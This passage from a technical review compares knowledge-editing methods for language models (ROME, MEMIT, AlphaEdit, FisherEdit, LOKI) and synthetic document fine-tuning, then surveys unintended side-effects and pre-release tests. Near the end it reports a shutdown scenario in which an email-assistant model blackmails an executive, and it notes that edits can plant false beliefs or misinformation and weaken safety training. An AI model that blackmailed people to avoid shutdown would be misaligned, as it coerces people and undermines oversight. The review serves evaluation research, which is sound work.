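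Norm anchoring hardly affected single edits. The exact length also mattered little, since raising $\tau$ from 4.6 to 6.0 changed the overall score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

The main test covered all 20,877 CounterFact edits, made one at a time. As before, the last column shows whether the model still prefers the right answer for similar subjects.

| Model and method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
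|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 7.18% | 9.39% | 89.79% |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 50.95% | 50.95% | 49.05% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 66.27% | 58.75% | 49.98% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit with anchoring | 97.95% | 82.71% | 60.44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, unedited | 12.58% | 15.26% | 86.24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 84.59% | 58.41% | 68.96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit with anchoring | 90.44% | 55.05% | 73.21% |

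The anchored model retains nearly all the new facts, which no other method in the test achieved on Llama 3. Its 60.44% on similar subjects is worse than it looks, because CounterFact only compares two answers. A broken model that ranks the same answer higher for every subject passes one of the two tests and fails the other, so its scores for edited prompts and similar subjects add up to 100%, as MEMIT's do. The baseline is therefore about 50%, and the anchored model has lost roughly three-quarters of the original model's lead over it.

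General language ability held up better. Liu and colleagues tracked the models' scores on MMLU and on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging sentiment and spotting contradictions. Scores fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits with the other editors. With anchored AlphaEdit, most scores stayed stable to the end, though the score on one test of recognising paraphrases declined noticeably.

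Anchoring helped MEMIT much less than it helped AlphaEdit. On Llama 3, MEMIT's combined CounterFact score fell to 60 or below after 400 edits without anchoring and after 1,500 with it. AlphaEdit's score fell that far after 4,000 edits without anchoring and never did with it. So growing weights can't be the whole problem, and AlphaEdit must contribute something that anchoring doesn't.

### Protecting the weights that matter most

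Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that AlphaEdit's projection, which is meant to keep changes away from directions that existing facts use, does very little at its usual setting. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions in each layer were strong enough for the projection to remove. Switching the projection off barely changed the scores in most of the settings they tried.

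The penalty on large changes mattered much more. With a very weak penalty, each batch of edits changed the weights more than the last, and the changes grew by many orders of magnitude over the series. With a penalty of 0.001 or more, the changes stayed bounded. A stricter projection protected similar subjects but caused more edits to fail, because the removed directions also carry information needed for the new facts.

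These tests made about 1,000 edits in batches of 100, or ten updates, so they don't conflict with the finding that AlphaEdit breaks down after thousands of separate updates.

AlphaEdit's penalty treats every weight alike. FisherEdit, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, makes important weights more expensive to change:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \|\Delta W K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta W K_p\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta W_{ij}^2$$

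The first term fits the new facts and the second protects earlier edits. The symbols are the same as in AlphaEdit. $F_{ij}$ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. It is the average squared gradient of the prediction error with respect to that weight, measured on 1,000 MMLU questions. For small weight changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, half the sum approximates how far the model's output probabilities shift.

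Suppose a row must change its output for the key (1, 1) by 2, and its two weights have sensitivities of 4 and 1. With a very small $\lambda$, FisherEdit adds 0.4 to the first weight and 1.6 to the second. ROME made the same change in the worked example when the first neuron's average squared activation was 4. But ROME measures how active a neuron is, while FisherEdit measures how much each weight affects the predictions, which can be very little even when the neuron is very active.

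In the main CounterFact run on Llama 3, FisherEdit scored 75.7% on similar subjects and AlphaEdit scored 73.3%. Averaged over three random orders of the same edits, FisherEdit's lead nearly disappeared (73.9% to 73.8%). It kept more of its lead on paraphrases, with 92.7% to AlphaEdit's 90.2%.

Protection improved more on RippleEdits, which tests other facts about the edited subject. In OLMo 3, FisherEdit preserved 42.3% of these facts and AlphaEdit preserved 33.4%, though each figure comes from a single run. Both scores are low, as expected for methods whose keys depend only on the subject.

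FisherEdit also did less damage to ordinary text prediction. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.8 after 200 FisherEdit edits to 11.1 after 1,000, and it rose more with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit also made the model worse at programming and at answering graduate-level science questions, while its performance on both stayed stable with FisherEdit. Preparing FisherEdit took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours for AlphaEdit.

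### Changing only what the weights ignore

Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) designed *LOKI*, which is different from the LoKI described earlier, to avoid collecting any data about old knowledge. In Llama 3 8B, $W_{\text{down}}$ maps 14,336 activations to 4,096 output numbers, so it must map at least 10,240 independent input directions to zero. LOKI trains a new fact by gradient descent but lets the weights change only along these directions, which form the matrix's null space.

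Suppose a layer has two neurons and one output, with weights (1, 1). These weights map the direction (1, −1) to zero, so LOKI may add any multiple of that direction to them. Adding (1, −1) changes the weights to (2, 0). The output for the key (1, 1) is still 2, but the output for (1, 0) rises from 1 to 2. Existing facts are safe only if their keys have no component in the direction that the weight matrix maps to zero.

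The paper's theoretical argument doesn't guarantee safety. According to the argument, training builds the matrix from the keys it encounters, so a direction in which no key has a component has no effect on the matrix's output. Safety requires the converse, that no key has a component in a direction that doesn't affect the output, and the small layer shows how that can fail. The argument also assumes that the starting weights contribute nothing in the unused directions, but those weights are normally random.

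The restriction helps a great deal. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 on zsRE, LOKI's locality was 0.88 with the projection and 0.49 without it. AlphaEdit scored 0.65 in the same test, and the model also recalled more of the new facts with LOKI. Some of LOKI's success comes from choosing different layers for each edit, mostly late ones. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that edits can work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

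LOKI's advantage was largest on longer texts. When Eskandar and colleagues corrected 600 false passages in Llama 3's output, one after another, locality was 0.85 with LOKI and 0.05 with AlphaEdit. But after 75 edits on a set of newer facts in GPT-J, locality was only 0.81 with LOKI and 0.97 with AlphaEdit, so neither way of choosing directions is safer on every task.

### Drift in the hidden states

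Questions with known answers can check only a small part of what a model knows, so some researchers compare its internal vectors before and after editing. Liu and colleagues compared them on 1,000 unrelated factual prompts. After 100 MEMIT edits, the vectors in the edited layer had moved away from their original positions and spread out, and after 500 edits both effects were much larger. Later layers then received inputs unlike those they had learned to process. Anchoring kept the vectors close to their original positions.

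In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for drift near each edited fact. They added random noise to the embeddings of the edited prompt and measured the cosine similarity between the model's final vectors before and after 1,000 edits. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.6% of the edited prompts, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.68. The average for Llama 3 was 0.83.

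The cosine should not be a perfect 1, because some noisy prompts are very close to the edited one and the model's response to those should change. Most noisy embeddings also match no real text, so a low cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the model would answer an actual question wrongly.

The measure did lead to a useful remedy. Liu, Chen and colleagues modified the search for the target output to penalize changes in the model's predictions on noisy prompts. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3, this raised the score for similar subjects from 77.2% to 80.0%, compared with 90.0% before editing. It also lowered success on paraphrases from 91.8% to 90.4%.

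### Small changes in rarely used directions

A change can be small overall and still be large for a particular direction. Ren and colleagues made this the basis of a theory of why editing harms reasoning. They collect a layer's vectors for $n$ inputs, subtract the average, and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions $u_k$ and their singular values $\sigma_k$. The typical size of the vectors along $u_k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit moves a vector by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

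$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

If typical values are 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, an edit that shifts both by 0.1 produces an $R_k$ of 0.01 in the first and 10 in the second. If every edit shifts the values the same way, $R_k$ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

The theory rests on three assumptions:

- **Some directions have very small typical values.** In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about 4,900 and the smallest about 0.00004.
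- **Each edit is small.** A linear approximation can then predict its effect on the vectors.
- **The directions stay roughly the same from one edit to the next.** Otherwise the changes can't be added up along a fixed direction.

The evidence for these assumptions is uneven. The smallest singular values are about a hundred-millionth of the largest, close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so they may be partly numerical noise. Measured by effective rank, most layers in the paper's main table still use more than three-quarters of their dimensions. Ren and colleagues also found that the weakest directions shift quickly during a series of edits, so the third assumption fails where $R_k$ is largest.

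A large $R_k$ doesn't necessarily do harm either. The next layer multiplies the vector by fixed weights, so a change of 0.1 has the same effect on the result whether the typical value was 10 or 0.01. Ren and colleagues accept that their ratio indicates a risk but doesn't by itself predict failure. They calculated rank correlations between the median $R_k$ and each editing score. Asterisks mark the statistically significant correlations.

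| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86* | −0.86* | −0.91* | −0.86* |
| MEMIT | −0.96* | −0.42 | −0.73* | −0.81* |
| WISE | −0.77* | −0.08 | −0.49 | −0.66 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

WISE writes edits to an extra memory beside the original weights. Half the correlations are significant, but none of AlphaEdit's are. The reported p-values imply only nine measurements per method. Both $R_k$ and the damage tend to increase as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A better test would be to measure both after the same number of edits, for facts with different values of $R_k$.

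### A benchmark in which retrieval wins

Ren and colleagues also ran a large comparison under conditions closer to ordinary use, in which the models generated complete answers and another language model judged whether they were correct. The table shows results on zsRE for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. SCR stores the new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones for each question and leaves the weights unchanged. GRACE also keeps its edits outside the original weights.

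| Method | Reliability, one edit | Locality, one edit | Reliability, series | Locality, series | Portability, series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 15.5 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 13.5 | 46.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 15.5 | 38.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 15.5 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

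SCR far outperformed every method that changed the weights, but it slows down each answer. Weight edits take longer to make but don't add to the time per answer.

Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the original model, so the unedited model should score 100, but it scores 15.5. Most likely, the judge compared the answers with the correct ones instead of the original model's, and the original model got only 15.5% right. GRACE and SCR also score exactly 15.5, which is consistent with this explanation because neither should affect unrelated questions.

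If so, AlphaEdit's 8.0 means the model kept about half of its original accuracy on unrelated questions. That is serious damage, but much less than losing 92% of its answers. The same caution applies to AlphaEdit's reported locality of 8.4 on Llama 3.1 8B.

The results for reasoning are also mixed, although the paper concludes that weight edits "consistently degrade core LLM capabilities". On the reasoning model, ROME lowered average accuracy by 2.7 points after 10 edits and reduced it to almost zero after 100. MEND reduced it to zero after 10. AlphaEdit did hardly any damage after 100 edits and slightly improved some scores, but it did much worse when the new knowledge described events involving several people or attributes at once.

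### Why the studies disagree

Some papers present AlphaEdit as almost harmless and others as destructive. Much of the disagreement comes from how they count damage. All the studies below measured AlphaEdit's effect on unrelated zsRE questions in models from the Llama 3 family.

| Study | Edits | Unedited | After AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eskandar and colleagues | 1,000 | 100% (implied) | 65% |
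| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 1,000 | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | 19,086 | 32.1% | 1.6% |
| Ren and colleagues, reasoning model | Full test series | 15.5% | 8.0% |

The score falls by about a third in the first row but rises slightly in the second. The second study's score can miss damage. It measures how often the model's answers match a reference answer, which the original model gave only 32% of the time, so it doesn't change when an edit replaces one wrong answer with another. The third study used the same kind of score and found almost total failure, but after 19 times as many edits.

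The damage depends on the number of updates as well as the number of facts. GPT-J kept most of its answers about similar subjects after MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts in one batch, but when Liu and colleagues added facts one at a time, MEMIT broke down after 1,600. Adding facts in large batches may therefore avoid much of the damage, but a system that must correct each error immediately can't wait to collect a batch.

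The decoding method also affects the scores. A model can pass CounterFact's two-answer comparison even if it cannot write a sentence, and teacher forcing hides other errors. Free generation exposes both problems, which is one reason Ren and colleagues report such low reliability scores even after a single edit.

Studies with similar designs can report very different results. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that MEMIT succeeded on 94.3% of the edited prompts after about 1,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, while Yang and colleagues report 48.0%. Yang and colleagues used the chat version of the model and put every prompt in its chat format, which may explain part of the gap. Because a baseline's score can vary this much between studies, a new method's lead of one or two points over it means little.

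## Unrequested changes in behaviour

After an injection, a model can keep its scores in arithmetic and general knowledge and still behave differently in ways nobody asked for. It may mention the new fact where it is irrelevant, treat invented companies as real, or answer ethical questions differently. Benchmarks with fixed questions tend to miss such changes because their designers have to guess in advance what might change.

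### Comparing free text

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, compared what a model writes before and after editing, without deciding beforehand what to look for. They used ROME to make ten edits in a row to Llama 3 8B. The edits came from zsRE and concerned two dates of death, two parents, two universities, two people's last residences, and the years in which a missile and a class of locomotive entered service.

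Ordinary tests showed only mild signs of unrequested changes. The score on the edited questions rose from 0.36 to 0.98, and locality was 0.80. Shifts were close to zero on a test of 135 personality traits and opinions, which compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

The free-text comparison takes five steps:

1. Collect groups of related prompts. Pope and colleagues used the 135 groups of statements from the personality test, 15 groups of questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and 50 groups of unfinished sentences from BOLD, a set designed to measure social bias.
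2. Have both models write short answers to the same prompts.
3. For each group, show GPT-5 20 answers from each model and ask it to describe how they differ.
4. Give a second language model that description and 200 new answers, one at a time, without revealing which model wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of the original model.
5. Keep the description if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for testing many descriptions at once.

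The table gives averages over three runs. The last two columns show the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than one from the edited model, so 0.5 means the score distinguishes the two models' answers no better than guessing.

| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Descriptions kept | Same group of prompts | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality test | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
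| BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 | 0.681 |

GPT-5 then summarised the surviving descriptions as themes. The edited model often treated a prompt as an assessment, adding rating scales or diagnostic labels. Its answers tended to move towards the politics of Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and in one group of BOLD prompts it routinely described entertainers as political figures. It also endorsed dominance and maximising utility more often, and was more likely to justify harm or deception.

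The topics fit the edits, although none of the edits mentions Belarus. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as a person's last place of residence, another gave Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, and the missile was Soviet. The bug in ROME's original code is an unlikely cause, because it affects one-token subjects at the start of a prompt, and none of the ten questions starts with its subject.

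To check the method, Pope and colleagues told a Gemini model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power. In every run, at least one description identified the assigned persona, and on average 65% of the groups of prompts about other personas produced a matching description. The method doesn't always find differences, since none of the 135 descriptions from the personality test survived for a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter. Comparing an unedited model with itself would be a stricter control.

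The ethical change is less certain than the change of topic. The test in step 5 applies to a whole description, so one that mentions both Albania and a preference for dominance could pass because of Albania alone. The themes were not tested statistically. The result also comes from one model, one editing method and one set of ten facts. Repeating the experiment with ten facts about a different subject, such as Brazilian football, would show whether the drift depends on the content of the edits and whether the ethical change appears again.

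### New text that affects unrelated answers

Training on a single text can cause a similar spread. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) generated 1,320 texts, ranging from true statements to scrambled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". They trained a separate copy of a model on each text by including the text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data.

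One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming. For a keyword $w$ and a set of other prompts $T$ on the same theme, they measure it as

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid T)}\right]$$

If the probability of "vermilion" as the colour of sand rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100, so a mistake can have a high score and still be rare. The usual locality tests could miss it because they use subjects similar to the edited one, and sand has little in common with joy.

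The best predictor of priming was the keyword's probability in the text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, and more predictable ones caused very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce the pattern. The relationship was much weaker when Sun and colleagues put the texts in the prompt instead. A fact that contradicts pretraining is improbable by definition, so injecting it into the weights is likely to cause priming.

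They found two remedies, though they can't explain why priming happens. The first adds intermediate ideas to the text to make the keyword less surprising. For example, a text about joy might describe a bright red pigment before naming vermilion. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Plain paraphrases helped less in PaLM 2.

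The second remedy discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and keeps the rest. Sun and colleagues discovered it by accident; the usual practice is to keep the largest changes. In PaLM 2, the remedy cut priming by a median of 96% and left memorisation largely intact. The model predicted Wikipedia text no worse than before, but that is a narrow check of its other abilities.

### Mentions where the claim is irrelevant

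Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) repeats a claim across thousands of documents, so the claim can become too prominent. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous support from the regulator's advisers. They then asked it questions that didn't require mentioning the drug. In one example, the model brought up Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

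The count included every mention of the drug or the vote, whether the answer gave the true or the false version. Training on the documents alone made such mentions much more common than in the original model. Of the two safeguards in the SDF recipe, mixing in web pages reduced the mentions, and the marker at the start of each document reduced them further.

Other remedies worked less well. Using 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 strongly reduced the mentions but also weakened the belief. A penalty for changing the model's predictions on web pages helped only when it was very strong. Even with the marker and the web pages, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

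Prompt-conditioned SDF trains a model to believe any claim in a labelled field of its prompt, but the behaviour can also appear in conversations without the field. When Sutradhar and Roger trained only on documents, this happened at a rate of 0.56, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF. They therefore added ordinary instructions, with answers from the original model, to the training data. The two higher learning rates they tried also made the model believe claims when the field was absent.

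### Invented evidence and invented entities

Language models hallucinate when they state invented things as fact. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, among the evidence that learning new texts can cause this. Priming is one form of hallucination, and inventing support for the injected claim is another.

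Sutradhar and Roger publish an example in which the prompt to a Llama 3.1 8B model contained one false sentence about an economic theorem, claiming that central banks must raise interest rates when prices fall. The model added that the US Federal Reserve had done so in 1937 "exactly as the theorem predicted", and that economic output then grew by 8.4%. Neither claim was in the prompt, so someone who checked only the injected sentence would miss most of the false content.

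Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested whether such training also weakens a model's general sense of what exists. They ask whether an entity $e$ is real or fictional, start the answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of the two possible continuations:

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

The separation is the average for real entities minus the average for invented ones. It is 1 for a model that tells them apart perfectly and 0 for one that can't. Subtracting cancels any general preference for the word "real".

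Sutradhar and Roger applied the test to Qwen3-8B, using 24 invented names, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, and 24 real entities of the same types. The SDF figures are averages over 25 models, each trained on one false fact.

| Model | $p$, real entities | $p$, invented entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on a single fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
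| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The SDF models became far more likely to accept names they had never seen, but their confidence in real entities didn't fall. They did better with famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, where separation fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. Accuracy on MMLU, graduate-level science questions and grade-school mathematics stayed within the margin of error, so ability benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

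Nutter and colleagues found larger effects when the documents described an AI model with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. In Qwen3-14B, separation fell from 87.4 to 31.4 points out of 100, and the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The linear truth probes they trained also showed less separation, but mainly because real entities now looked less real. Both averages are therefore worth reporting, as well as the difference.

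The same study measured how strong a model's preferences are. The model repeatedly chooses between pairs of items from a list of 500, and a score of 0 means that it chooses at random. A model that picks the same item in each pair 80% of the time would score 60. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over five false claims, with all scores out of 100.

| Version | Belief in the claims | Separation | Abilities | Strength of preferences |
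|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| SDF | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| SDF, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

Here SDF did reduce ability scores. The average includes following instructions and calling tools, which Sutradhar and Roger's three benchmarks don't cover, and this may explain some of the difference.

Grafting, the remedy that Nutter and colleagues propose, changes where the training happens. Developers first pretrain a model on ordinary text and then train it further to become a chat assistant. SDF usually starts from the finished assistant. Grafting trains on the documents at the earlier stage and adds the resulting weight change $\Delta$ to the assistant:

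$$\theta_{\text{grafted}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta$$

In the third row of the table, ordinary SDF was stopped when the model's belief was about as strong as the grafted model's. It still did much more damage than grafting, so the benefit of grafting doesn't come from a weaker belief.

However, grafting requires access to the pretrained model and can weaken the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach. In Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary SDF raised the score for the trained habits from 27.2 to 74.6, while grafting raised it only to 42.5. The marker in the SDF recipe weakened the trained habits too, lowering their score by 12.8 points in Qwen3-14B while reducing the model's belief in invented entities from 58.8% to 27.7%.

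Both studies injected content through documents. Neither tested ROME or AlphaEdit, so it is unknown whether a closed-form edit weakens a model's sense of reality in the same way.

### Ethics, bias and refusals

Sutradhar and Roger also tested a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in a simulated company. The model acts as an email assistant that is about to be shut down and finds compromising information about the executive responsible for the shutdown. The original model blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs. After prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning, it did so in 33.

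The drop in blackmail is welcome, but neither training stage was meant to cause it. The researchers wanted a model whose beliefs they could change in order to test its behaviour, but the training had already changed that behaviour. By contrast, Jose and Stastny's documents about reward hacking made blackmail much more common. A developer therefore can't assume that an injection will leave such behaviour unchanged, or predict which way it will change.

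Training a model on harmful content in one subject can also affect its behaviour in others. Repeating earlier work, Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on conversations containing either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to 15% and 17% of harmless, unrelated questions. A false fact such as a wrong date of birth is unlikely to have the same effect, because these conversations taught harmful advice. With the grafted version, the rate was close to zero at normal strength but rose to between 12% and 16% when the researchers multiplied the weight change by 2.5 or 3, so grafting had suppressed the tendency without removing it.

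Most of the evidence on social bias concerns edits that insert prejudiced content. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which even minimal edits amplified biased behaviour, which was then hard to control. It also describes work showing that editing a few responses can weaken a model's safety training and make harmful answers more common. These results show how far a small change can spread, but not how often an ordinary factual correction has such effects. Someone could also deliberately use editing to plant misinformation or prejudice, and Mao and colleagues warn that this is hard to detect because the model's general abilities largely survive.

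Slocum and colleagues measured a milder change in refusals. On questions about events after its knowledge cutoff, the original Llama 3.3 70B declined to answer about half the time. After SDF implanted false versions of these events, the model declined 20% of the time. Some of this drop is intended, since the model now has an answer to give. It would be a fault if the model also became more willing to answer questions about recent events it had never learned about.

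### Tests before release

A developer can check for these failures by giving the original and updated models the same prompts under the same settings. Running the original model twice shows how much answers vary by chance. The free-text comparison is the broadest test and fairly cheap. At the prices Pope and colleagues paid, generating and checking the 200 descriptions for the ROME model cost about $20, excluding the cost of running the two models.

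| Test | Failure reported above |
|---|---|
| Compare free text on varied prompts, with a judge that doesn't know which model wrote it | Drift towards Albania and the USSR after ten edits |
| Ask other questions on the same theme and measure the probability of the injected words | Vermilion sand and water |
| Ask distantly related questions, and unrelated ones that contain trigger words | Relyvrio in career advice |
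| Repeat these questions without any marker or field that is supposed to trigger the claim | Leakage from prompt-conditioned SDF |
| Ask for evidence for the injected fact and check each detail | An invented history for a false theorem |
| Ask whether matched real and invented entities exist, and report both averages | Belief in invented entities rising from 0.008 to 0.343 |
| Offer choices between pairs of items, in both orders | Preferences less than half as strong after SDF |
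| Ask harmless questions outside the injected subject and rate the answers for misalignment | Misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice |
| Simulate work in which the model could blackmail or deceive someone | Blackmail falling from 121 to 33 of 240 runs |
| Ask the same question about people from different social groups | Bias amplified by minimal edits |
| Send harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them | Safety training weakened by a few edits |
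| Ask about recent events that the injection didn't cover | Fewer refusals after SDF |
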